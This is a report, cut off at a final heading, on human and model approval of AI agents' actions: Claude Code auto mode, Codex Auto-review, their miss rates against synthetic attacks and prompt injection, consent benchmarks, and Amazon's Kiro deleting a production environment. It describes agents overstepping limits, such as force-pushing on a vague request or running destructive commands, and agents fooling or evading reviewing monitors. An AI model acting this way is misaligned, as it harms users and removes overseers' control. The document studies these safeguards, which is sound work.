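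Auto mode pauses after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes. OpenAI interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. The user can then authorise one retry of a specific refused action. The reviewer also checks the retry, and may refuse it again if OpenAI's policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

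These limits work less well when no user is present. In its first report, Anthropic said that Claude Code would end a non-interactive run once it reached the limit, and called the limit a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent. According to the current documentation, the refused action is still blocked, but the agent keeps working. Each new attempt is reviewed, with no limit on the number of attempts in these runs.

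Sometimes the reviewing model gives no usable answer. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex's reviewer refuses the action if it times out or returns malformed output. Claude Code likewise refuses an action when a review on Anthropic's servers returns no verdict. A technical fault therefore delays the user but doesn't let an unreviewed action through.

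### Ten thousand actions at OpenAI

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, published an "illustrative" snapshot of Codex at work inside OpenAI.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| The agent acted inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 |
| The agent asked to leave the sandbox | 720 |
| – The reviewer approved | 713 |
| – The reviewer refused | 7 |
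| – – The agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| – – The agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. With Auto-review, only three did, a 240-fold reduction that is consistent with OpenAI's general claim of roughly 200-fold. The agent still has to ask about the same 720 actions, so its discretion hasn't changed, but it has much more autonomy because a model now reviews the requests and a person rarely steps in.

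Most of the agent's freedom comes from the sandbox, which covers 93% of the actions. A tighter sandbox would send more requests to the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios depend on the work and the configuration. Refusals can also be fairly common per session even when they are rare per action. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one.

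The snapshot gives very little information about safety, because it doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful, or whether the seven refused ones were. Trębacz and colleagues also report that the reviewer approves 99.1% of requests in real traffic, measured on requests that users had approved. This is good evidence that the reviewer seldom blocks work that people would allow. But users often approve commands without reading them, so a reviewer that approved requests with as little scrutiny could reach a similar figure.

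### False blocks and misses

Anthropic measured two error rates for each stage of auto mode. It measured the false-block rate, the share of harmless actions that a review wrongly stops, on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. It measured the miss rate on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
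|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only actions that the filter has flagged, so it can release an action but can't catch one that the filter let through. Each release either corrects a false block or allows an action that should have been blocked.

Suppose that one in a thousand reviewed actions is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the filter alone would wrongly block about 850 and let through fewer than one of the ten dangerous ones. Adding the reasoning stage would reduce the wrong blocks to about 40 but let through nearly two dangerous actions. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the extra action let through deletes a scratch file, but not if it deletes a customer database.

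Anthropic examined the misses and found that the model had usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. The current rule that an approval must name the dangerous detail addresses the same weakness, though the documentation gives no new miss rate.

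The 17% miss rate comes from about nine missed actions out of 52, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% is similarly uncertain, with an interval of roughly 2% to 17%. No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Because of how the reasoning stage works, we can be confident that it adds misses, but not that it adds ten percentage points.

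The 52 cases may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so harm that nobody noticed is missing. The set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session before anyone can add a case. Synthetic cases avoid this shortage, but whoever writes them decides how hard to make them.

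### Why the error rates don't form a ranking

OpenAI reports that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, a miss rate of 9.7%. Anthropic's figure is 17%, but results for auto mode alone vary too much to conclude from this that OpenAI's reviewer is better.

| Product | Test cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,053 dangerous commands, also shown to paid testers | 11% |
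| Auto mode | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections, three attack categories | 0.7% |

Auto mode's miss rate was 17% on one test set and 5.7% on another. Anthropic changed the product between some tests, but not between these two. Miss rates also depend on which categories are counted. OpenAI's is 0.7% for prompt injection, in which planted text redirects the agent, but 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

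The two reviewers also have different jobs. Codex's reviewer never receives actions that stay inside the sandbox, so any harm those actions cause can't count as a miss. A fair comparison would give both agents the same tasks and count all the resulting harm, regardless of which safeguard failed.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to find where auto mode failed. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the reviewing model mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public. The miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%, but these included attacks Anthropic had studied, so the results on attacks it hadn't seen are more informative. On the unseen attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously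 caught, which would bring a 12% miss rate down to about 8%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. No attacks succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. This gap mostly reflects differences between the agents rather than the reviewers, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing left to stop, and the test is more informative about Codex. With full access, Codex fell to 19.03% of attacks, and Auto-review and its sandbox together prevented about two thirds of these. OpenAI released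 a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

These figures can hide auto mode's weakness against commands that look ordinary but run harmful code. In the academic paper *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on 682 tasks that could lead to harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without any approval and 14.8% with auto mode. In a further 102 tasks, an ordinary-looking command ran project code that secretly deleted or overwrote files. Harm occurred in 71.6% of these without approval and 62.7% with auto mode. The command's text doesn't reveal what the code will do, which is also a problem when a prompt shows a person only the command.

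The researchers used an OpenAI model as the reviewer and another company's model as the agent, so these are not error rates for the product Anthropic ships. The runs without approval also used simpler software than Claude Code. The comparison with Caper, the researchers' own system, is better controlled because it was made inside Claude Code with the same models. Caper first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows the reviewing model what changed, and restores the copy if the model refuses the command. It cut harm in the hidden-code tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%, which suggests that reviewing models need better evidence more than stricter instructions. But Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, and hostile code might do nothing harmful until it runs outside that copy.

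### Changes in October and November 2026

Auto mode has spread beyond programming. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The published tests concern Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence of how well the reviewing model judges other kinds of work. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, non-interactive runs are an exception to the wider default and start with manual approval, as do sessions under the configuration for American health-privacy law.

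Some of the other changes make approval stricter. According to Anthropic's change log for 30 October, users can no longer approve a blocked action whose full text they can't read. Until 6 November, some sessions with usage reporting switched off fell back on a reviewing model called from the user's machine when Anthropic's servers couldn't check an action. Those sessions now ask the user or refuse the action.

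By contrast, a change on 9 November gave the agent more discretion. Claude can write "mods", pieces of code that run inside Claude Code, and in auto mode these now turn on without user approval. A mod's operations also run without a prompt, even if the user has a rule requiring one, but outright prohibitions and company policy still apply.

Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, an unofficial collection, lists a November change to Codex that reuses the reviewer's history in some reviews, but it does not explain how the change affects errors.

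### One model judging another

One objection to both products is that approval no longer involves anyone independent of the company that built the agent. A Claude model reviews Claude by default, and OpenAI launched Auto-review with its own GPT-5.4 as the reviewer. Models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so if the agent wrongly treats a vague request as permission, the reviewer may do so too.

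This objection is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) cautions that language models acting as evaluators can favour outputs like their own, but it raises this as a limitation of its own grading and doesn't test approval of actions. Auto mode's mistakes about consent fit the objection, but a hurried person could make them too.

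Both companies try to make the reviewer independent by giving it a different task. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent trained to finish its work is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Anthropic also gives the reviewer different information by withholding the agent's explanations. These measures help against an agent that argues its way past a safeguard, but they help less when both models share a misunderstanding.

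The companies acknowledge other limits. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused, and they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. They add that Auto-review can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, since the model could word its request innocently or do damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic likewise says that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

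They mainly reply that the realistic alternative is often no review at all. Codex users who tire of prompts can switch to full access, which also removes the sandbox. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own users let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox. One user had a standing rule that let Codex start another copy of itself with the checks off. A reviewing model that misses one dangerous action in six is a large improvement over that.

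The reply is weaker for people who would have read the prompts, and auto mode now covers them by default as well. They may be a minority, given how few dangerous commands the paid testers caught, but they include people whose mistakes would have serious consequences. They can also do better than using one kind of reviewer for everything. In auto mode, a user can write a rule that always sends a particular command, such as a deployment to production, to a person. Anthropic's reviewing model also refuses some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, whatever the user has said in the conversation. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, whereas a model or a tired developer might not.

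Real authority also shifts towards whoever writes the reviewing model's instructions. Both companies let users adjust the model's policy, but most will probably keep the defaults. Anthropic's first report listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch as blocked in auto mode, but the current documentation lists it as allowed by default. If a user never opened the settings, her agent is now allowed to change the main version of her code without asking her.

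## What approval steps do to task completion in controlled tests

An approval step creates two obligations. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) call them refusal safety and authorisation completeness in their November preprint, *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*. Refusal safety fails if a refused action takes effect at all, even if the agent later reverses it. Authorisation completeness requires every approved action to take effect within a set number of turns, as long as it is still possible and its conditions still hold.

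Preventing forbidden actions and completing approved ones need separate measures because an agent can score perfectly on one by ignoring the other. On 100 of the study's cases, a program that refused everything prevented all the forbidden actions but completed none of the approved ones, while a program that executed everything completed all the actions, both approved and forbidden. Deng and colleagues fixed the reviewer's decisions in advance, so their results measure whether the work followed those decisions, not whether the decisions were good.

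### Approved and refused actions in a retail test

Three models acted as customer service agents for a simulated shop, where they cancelled orders, changed addresses and exchanged items. Each model ran 100 cases twice, once with an approval and once with a refusal. Deng and colleagues checked the shop's records instead of relying on the agent's account.

The models completed 293 of the 300 approved cases: 96 for GPT-6.1-Sol, 97 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 100 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They carried out none of the 300 refused actions, but with 100 refusals per model, the true rate at which any of them carries out refused actions could be as high as 3.7%.

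Some of the seven unfinished cases were plain mistakes. In one, the agent confused the address on the customer's profile with the address on the order. In another, it cancelled one order and then asked again about a second that the customer had already approved. But one agent stopped because an exchange would change the price, which most customers would want to know. Failures were more common when the approval covered only part of a batch or the agent had to remember it through further conversation. Unlike obeying a refusal, which only requires leaving something alone, completing an approval requires the agent to keep track of which approved actions remain.

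The models completed 97.9% of 3,300 further runs with approvals only. Restating exactly which actions the customer had approved raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150 on a matched set of tasks, but the improvement came from three tasks and could be due to chance. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no clear benefit.

### How software loses a decision

Much larger failures occurred in agent frameworks, the software that runs a model's tool calls, pauses them for approval and resumes them afterwards. In Google's Agent Development Kit, version 2.14.0, an agent proposed two order cancellations at the same time. When the reviewer approved both in one reply, the framework cancelled only one order. This happened in all three tasks with all three models. When the approvals arrived separately, both cancellations ran.

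CrewAI 1.15.37 failed to run some approved actions after pausing for approval. If a job splits into two parallel branches and one waits for a person's approval, the framework records the approval but doesn't reschedule the waiting step, so the step never runs. This left 336 of 672 approved actions undone. CrewAI blocked all 672 refused actions, so testing only refusals would not have revealed the problem. After Deng and colleagues fixed the scheduling in a copy of the code, all 672 approved actions ran.

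The 672 runs repeat 42 proposals under various conditions, which the researchers chose in order to expose faults, so the 50% failure rate doesn't estimate how often CrewAI's users lose approved work. The failures also occurred in particular versions, and later ones may not have them. When Deng and colleagues replayed saved proposals through OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph, they found no comparable losses. Where the fault does occur, however, the agent has less autonomy than the reviewer granted, and the reviewer may not know.

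The opposite failure appeared in n8n, a tool for building automated workflows. Deng and colleagues selected 100 public workflows with approval steps they could interpret, and 59 of these allowed a fair comparison between approving and rejecting. Four carried out the action even after a rejection. Three never checked the reviewer's answer before sending a customer reply, queuing a video or publishing a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the item's status to "Approved", and changing the status to "Pending" fixed it. An auditor who checked only that an approval step exists would pass all four.

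### Stale consent

Consent becomes stale when the conditions behind it change, or the person revises it, before the agent acts. Deng and colleagues tested this with banking tasks in the Agno framework (version 3.1.12). A reviewer approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment then settled, so the transfer would leave less than the reserve. Agno made the transfer anyway in all four runs with each model. In a related test, the user withdrew one transfer and approved another, but Agno executed the old transfer before processing her message.

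*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking consent again at the moment of execution. In this design, a separate program, not the agent, holds the password or token needed for the irreversible action. The program compares the pending action with the stored approval. The action must be identical to the one the reviewer approved, the same version of the policy must apply, and the workflow must have passed through the required approval step. If any check fails, the program blocks the action and sends it back for a new decision.

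This would stop a transfer whose amount changed after approval. But the account's reserve is not part of the transfer, so the program would miss the change in Agno's first test unless someone had also written a rule to check the balance. The evidence for the design is also limited. Bindschaedler and colleagues reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, which suggests the records are feasible to keep, but they didn't compare the design with an approval system in use.

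### Counting only the tasks completed within the rules

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tests whether web agents can finish office work without breaking rules. The current version has 375 tasks in a code-hosting service, a shop's back office and a customer database, with 3,057 rules. Some rules require the agent to ask the user before an irreversible step, such as deleting a customer's record. The main score, completion under policy, counts a task only if the agent finishes it and breaks no rule.

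In tests by Levy and colleagues, three agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% within the rules, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. Compliant completion fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on those with five or more. For these figures, a task counted as completed if the agent succeeded in any of three attempts. The agents completed between 2% and 5% of tasks within the rules on all three attempts.

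The 24.3% and 15.0% figures come from the same runs, with the rules in force throughout. The difference between them represents tasks that the agent finished while breaking a rule. It doesn't include tasks that a rule prevented the agent from finishing, so it doesn't measure how much the rules reduced completion. The overall completion rate, which includes runs that broke rules, was nearly the same however many rules applied. To measure how a consent rule affects completion, someone would have to run the same tasks without it.

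The test also can't show how agents respond to a refusal, because the simulated user approves every request. The software only checks whether the agent asked and whether its message resembled the required wording. All three agents used GPT-4o, an old model, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents.

In the newer *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which simulates business software, models avoided everything the rules prohibited in 84.8% to 95.2% of the 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions. Their success rates on these tasks were 8.8 to 20 points lower than on the 390 tasks without such prohibitions, but the two groups contain different work, so the restricted tasks may simply be harder. The model that complied most often, Nemotron Super 3 120B, ranked only 14th overall, so high compliance alone doesn't indicate a capable agent. Levy and colleagues found a small gap between completion and compliant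 completion for one of their weaker agents, which they explain by noting that an agent that gets stuck early has few chances to break a rule.

Rules can also help an agent complete tasks. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), adding a policy system to an agent called CUGA raised its success rate by 15 to 37.7 points. The tasks follow set business procedures, so the policies probably included instructions for doing the work as well as restrictions. The developers tested their own system, and one of their two benchmarks has only 26 tasks.

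### What a person adds besides permission

Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI lets users edit an agent's plan, answer its questions and approve risky actions. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested it on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that can require web browsing, reading files and running code. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and a language model played the user.

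| Simulated user | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – |
| A stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| The same model as the agent, with notes on each task | 51.9% | 10% |

The notes included a human-written plan for solving the task. With them, a user no more capable than the agent raised completion by 21.6 percentage points, even though the agent rarely asked for help. But the user also commented on the plan before work began, and in the 18% of tasks where the agent gave no final answer, the user supplied one. The notes often contained the correct answer, so part of the gain may come from the user solving the task for the agent.

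Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human help because real people can step in whenever they like. But real people also get distracted and take time to reply, while the simulated user answered every question immediately. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of approval, since the simulated user contributed knowledge as well as consent.

Half of the twelve people who tried the prototype thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, though several wanted to approve payments. Five wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task was vague. Four wanted an option to change the plan, in addition to approving or rejecting it.

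In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, leaving tasks that an agent can hardly ever complete without asking. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" doesn't define "quick". With all the information, four models solved between 67% and 91% of the tasks, depending on the model and type of work. When they had to notice the gaps and ask a simulated human, they solved between 1% and 39%.

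Trinh and colleagues designed the gaps so that guessing would fail, and an agent that misses one fails the whole task. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks but completed only 39% of the tasks. Missing a gap usually matters less in ordinary work, and the models tested are several months old. Still, the test shows that permission to ask does little to help an agent that doesn't know what it is missing.

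### When a stop is worth its cost

An approval step improves completion when the answer gives the agent information it can still use. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed part of the instructions from 84 tasks and supplied it at fixed points during the work. On a set of short tasks with software tools, agents that never learned a missing goal succeeded in at least one of three attempts 40% of the time. Success rose to 78% when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but only to 50% at three tenths, and by seven tenths learning it made no difference. Learning which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway.

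According to the paper's summary, clarification after the midpoint of a task is worse than no clarification, but the detailed results don't support this as a general rule. In software repair tasks, agents that learned a missing constraint very late still succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned it. In one set of simulated office tasks, when the goal was missing, the timing of clarification made no reliable difference, perhaps because agents seldom finished those tasks even with full instructions.

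These results add a reason to approve plans as well as commands. When an approval prompt appears before a final, irreversible action, the agent has already done most of the work. If the reviewer only then notices that the agent misunderstood the goal, much of that work is wasted.

Agents that ask more often don't necessarily complete more tasks. Gulati and colleagues also ran office tasks in which agents could ask a simulated user for missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions and succeeded in 3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% and succeeded in 11%. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the quality of questions matters more than their number.

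Whether an agent proceeds also depends on the form of the answer it gets. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separated requests for permission from requests for information, and replied to agents' questions with a fixed "Yes, go ahead with that action." Agents acted after 117 of 120 simple permission questions, but after only 75% of questions that asked for both permission and information, and a third of questions about timing. A reviewer who can only press "approve" can't tell an agent which of two files she meant, so the agent may remain stuck even after she approves.

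A principal also can't rely on the agent to decide when to stop and ask for approval. All ten models that Pochampally tested asked less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of cases when judging an action, but in only 4.2% when carrying out a task. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. But when a written rule determined whether to ask, the three models tested made the right choice at least 97% of the time. A principal who wants approval before payments or deletions should therefore write that rule down.

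Waiting for an answer delays an agent less if it has other work to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that send questions to the same person. Each agent can search for missing information, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Having more of this independent work can make it worthwhile to ask sooner. But the person then gets more questions, and in an organisation with few reviewers, the resulting queue can delay everyone's work.

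## Adding and removing a sign-off: Amazon's code rule and a procurement experiment

When a company requires human approval for work that AI has sped up, the queue for reviewers can grow quickly. The Financial Times reported that in March 2026 Amazon told junior and mid-level engineers in its retail business to get a senior engineer's sign-off on any AI-assisted change. Amazon denies introducing such a rule and has published no figures on what any tighter review achieved. Better evidence comes from a software company whose reviewers faced twice as many changes, and from a randomised experiment in Pakistan that relaxed an approval requirement.

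### The December interruption

The dispute began with a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. It affected Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their AWS spending, in one region. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup in which the software runs.

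Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". In a public statement, Amazon blamed user error and misconfigured access controls, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon sells coding agents to its cloud customers, so it has a reason to prefer this explanation. GeekWire, a technology news site, pointed out that the original story had already included Amazon's defence.

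The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers in this case didn't need the second person's approval that is normally required. If so, someone gave the engineer too much access, the agent inherited it, and the agent then made a destructive choice within it. Narrower permissions or a second approver could have prevented the deletion, whether the person or the agent was to blame.

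Amazon afterwards required peer review for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. This restores the missing approval by a second person, but only for access and not necessarily for each command. If a colleague approves broad access, an agent that inherits it may still be able to delete an environment without asking anyone.

### The March outages and the disputed rule

On 2 March 2026, Amazon's retail site showed customers wrong delivery times at checkout. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, which drew on other outlets' reports, Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. It reportedly lost another 6.3 million on 5 March, when a nearly six-hour outage kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. Amazon attributed the outage to a faulty software deployment.

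Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the retail site's technology, devoted a weekly meeting on 10 March to the outages. The Financial Times's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* relied on a briefing note and an email written before the meeting. Amazon later disputed much of the coverage in a published correction.

| Point in dispute | Financial Times | Amazon |
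|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the outages | The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a trend of incidents | One of the incidents reviewed involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| The underlying problem | The note cited new uses of generative AI that lacked established safeguards | An engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread too far |
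| The sign-off rule | Junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes | Reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false |
| The meeting | Treadwell asked staff to attend a meeting that is normally optional | The meeting was a routine weekly review |

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone removed the reference to generative AI from the note before the meeting. The removal doesn't settle what caused the outages, because Amazon may have wanted to hide an embarrassing finding or may have concluded that the finding was wrong. According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), Amazon said that its junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes, so it is unclear whether the rule ever took effect.

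The evidence is stronger for a broader measure. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, quotes Treadwell as announcing temporary practices that would "introduce controlled friction" into changes to about 335 critical retail systems. Canadian Occupational Safety describes this as a 90-day reset, during which engineers working on those systems need additional approvals, more documentation and automated reliability checks. Amazon's denial is compatible with this, because a company can require more approvals for its most important systems without making a special rule for engineers who use AI.

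A rule for critical systems also seems better designed than one for AI-assisted changes. When most engineers use AI, its involvement in a change is a poor indicator of how dangerous the change is. A rule based on AI use would require a senior engineer's sign-off for an AI-assisted correction to a help page but not for a handwritten change to the payment system. Engineers could also avoid the review by not mentioning that they had used AI, whereas it is much harder to disguise which system a change affects.

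Neither rule would necessarily have prevented the one March incident that Amazon links to an AI tool. An engineer acted on the tool's advice, so this was not a delegated agent making a change by itself. A senior reviewer might have recognised the advice as outdated, but only if the change was sent to her and she knew more about the system than the wiki contained. The December interruption is a better example of an agent having too much discretion.

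If the reset began in mid-March, its 90 days ended in mid-June 2026. Amazon has not published outage counts or approval wait times from before and after the reset. A fall in outages alone would be weak evidence that the approvals worked. Roytburg counts four high-severity incidents in the week that prompted the meeting, and a week that bad is usually followed by a better one, whatever the company does.

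### How a queue limits an agent

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* notes that Amazon already had ordinary code review, so the new part of the reported rule was a dedicated approval for AI-assisted work, which would have sent that work to a smaller group of people. How much this would slow work down depends heavily on how busy those people already are.

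Suppose that one senior engineer can review 10 changes a day. Changes arrive at random times, reviews vary in length, and she takes them in order. In the standard model of such a queue, the mean time from submission to sign-off, including the review itself, is

1 / (capacity − arrivals),

where capacity and arrivals are both in changes per day and the answer is in days.

| Changes arriving per day | Share of her time spent reviewing | Mean time to sign-off | Average number waiting or under review |
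|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 16 | 100% | Keeps growing | Grows by 6 a day |

Going from 8 to 9.5 changes a day adds less than a fifth to her work but makes everyone wait four times as long. At 8 a day, she has a fifth of her time free, so she can catch up after several changes arrive together. At 9.5 she has almost no free time, so each cluster of changes delays later ones for days.

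Eight junior engineers who each submit one change a day would give her a manageable load, but if coding agents double their output, she receives 16 a day and never catches up. After 20 working days, about 120 changes would be waiting, which would take her 12 days to review even if nobody submitted anything else. To get back to a half-day wait, she would have to be able to review 18 a day, so each review would have to take 44% less time. Alternatively, a second senior engineer could take half the changes, but would have to give up most of her own work.

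The agents in this example can still write and propose the same changes as before, so the rule leaves much of their discretion intact. But only ten of their changes can take effect each day. Producing changes faster would only lengthen the queue, though making them quicker to review would let more take effect.

Amazon may have been short of reviewers for other reasons. The company cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Roytburg, while it set a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units had to deal with more urgent incidents each day because of the job cuts, but Amazon disputes this. No one outside Amazon knows how many senior engineers were available to review code or how busy they were, so we can't use the calculation to estimate how long its engineers would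 have waited.

The model also assumes that the reviewer works the same way however long the queue gets. In practice, she can read less carefully, approve changes without comment, or let software do some of the reviewing.

### A company whose pull requests doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company shared its data but took no part in the analysis.

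| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Developers produced 2.09 times as many pull requests as before, but AI may not account for the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate of AI's effect is 1.46 times as many pull requests. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so even this estimate could be too high or too low. Whatever the cause, the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled, because the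 company's total grew 3.1 times and its pool of reviewers only 1.5 times.

In the queue above, doubling the load would have stopped the team from keeping up, but here review time rose by only about 12% when developers adopted AI. Reviewers seem to have coped mainly by leaving more changes to automated review and approving others without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. If the share of pull requests with a written comment fell from 39% to 21% while the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, the number with a comment grew about 1.7-fold, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. Careful human review therefore seems to have grown with the number of reviewers rather than the amount of code.

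A good change may need no comment, so a silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless. But pull requests were also getting longer. The median rose from 35 changed lines to 61, so a careful reviewer would have needed more time for each one. Approval fatigue could make this worse, so a company that responded by requiring human sign-off on everything might get more silent approvals instead of more scrutiny.

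The company saw no obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. This is some evidence that the company could reduce human review without a sudden rise in ordinary defects. Automated review may have caught problems that people used to catch, or human reviewers may not have caught many in the first place.

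But these measures are poorly suited to a company worried about outages. He and colleagues warn that the measures miss some defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. A steady rate of faults also means more faults in total as the number of changes grows. If one change in 10,000 causes a severe outage, a company that makes 10,000 changes a month would expect one such outage a month. If it made 3.1 times as many changes, it would expect about three, even though each change was as safe as before. Amazon's "trend of incidents" could have arisen this way without AI making any individual change worse. A few catastrophic mistakes could also occur among nearly 200,000 pull requests without visibly affecting the share that developers reverse.

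A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes also looks impractical because, by April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The rule would have applied to almost everything that junior and mid-level engineers wrote, without helping senior engineers find the changes that most needed their attention.

Open-source projects show the same tendency towards less review, though not uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the repositories of 224 organisations and AI developers. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people account for it. For contributors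 who each run many agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI pull requests, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

Some evidence also suggests that Amazon's reported rule singled out the right engineers to check. *On Autopilot?* (2026) compared open-source contributors by their ownership of the code, meaning how much responsibility they had for the part they were changing. Changes by contributors with no ownership took longer to merge when made without AI, but when made with AI they merged faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. Most AI-assisted changes closed without any explicit review. The contributors may have been using AI for simpler tasks, which would justify a lighter review. Still, requiring an experienced engineer to check work by people who don't know the code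 well would fill a gap in review, provided that the engineer had time to do it.

### Relaxing an approval in Punjab

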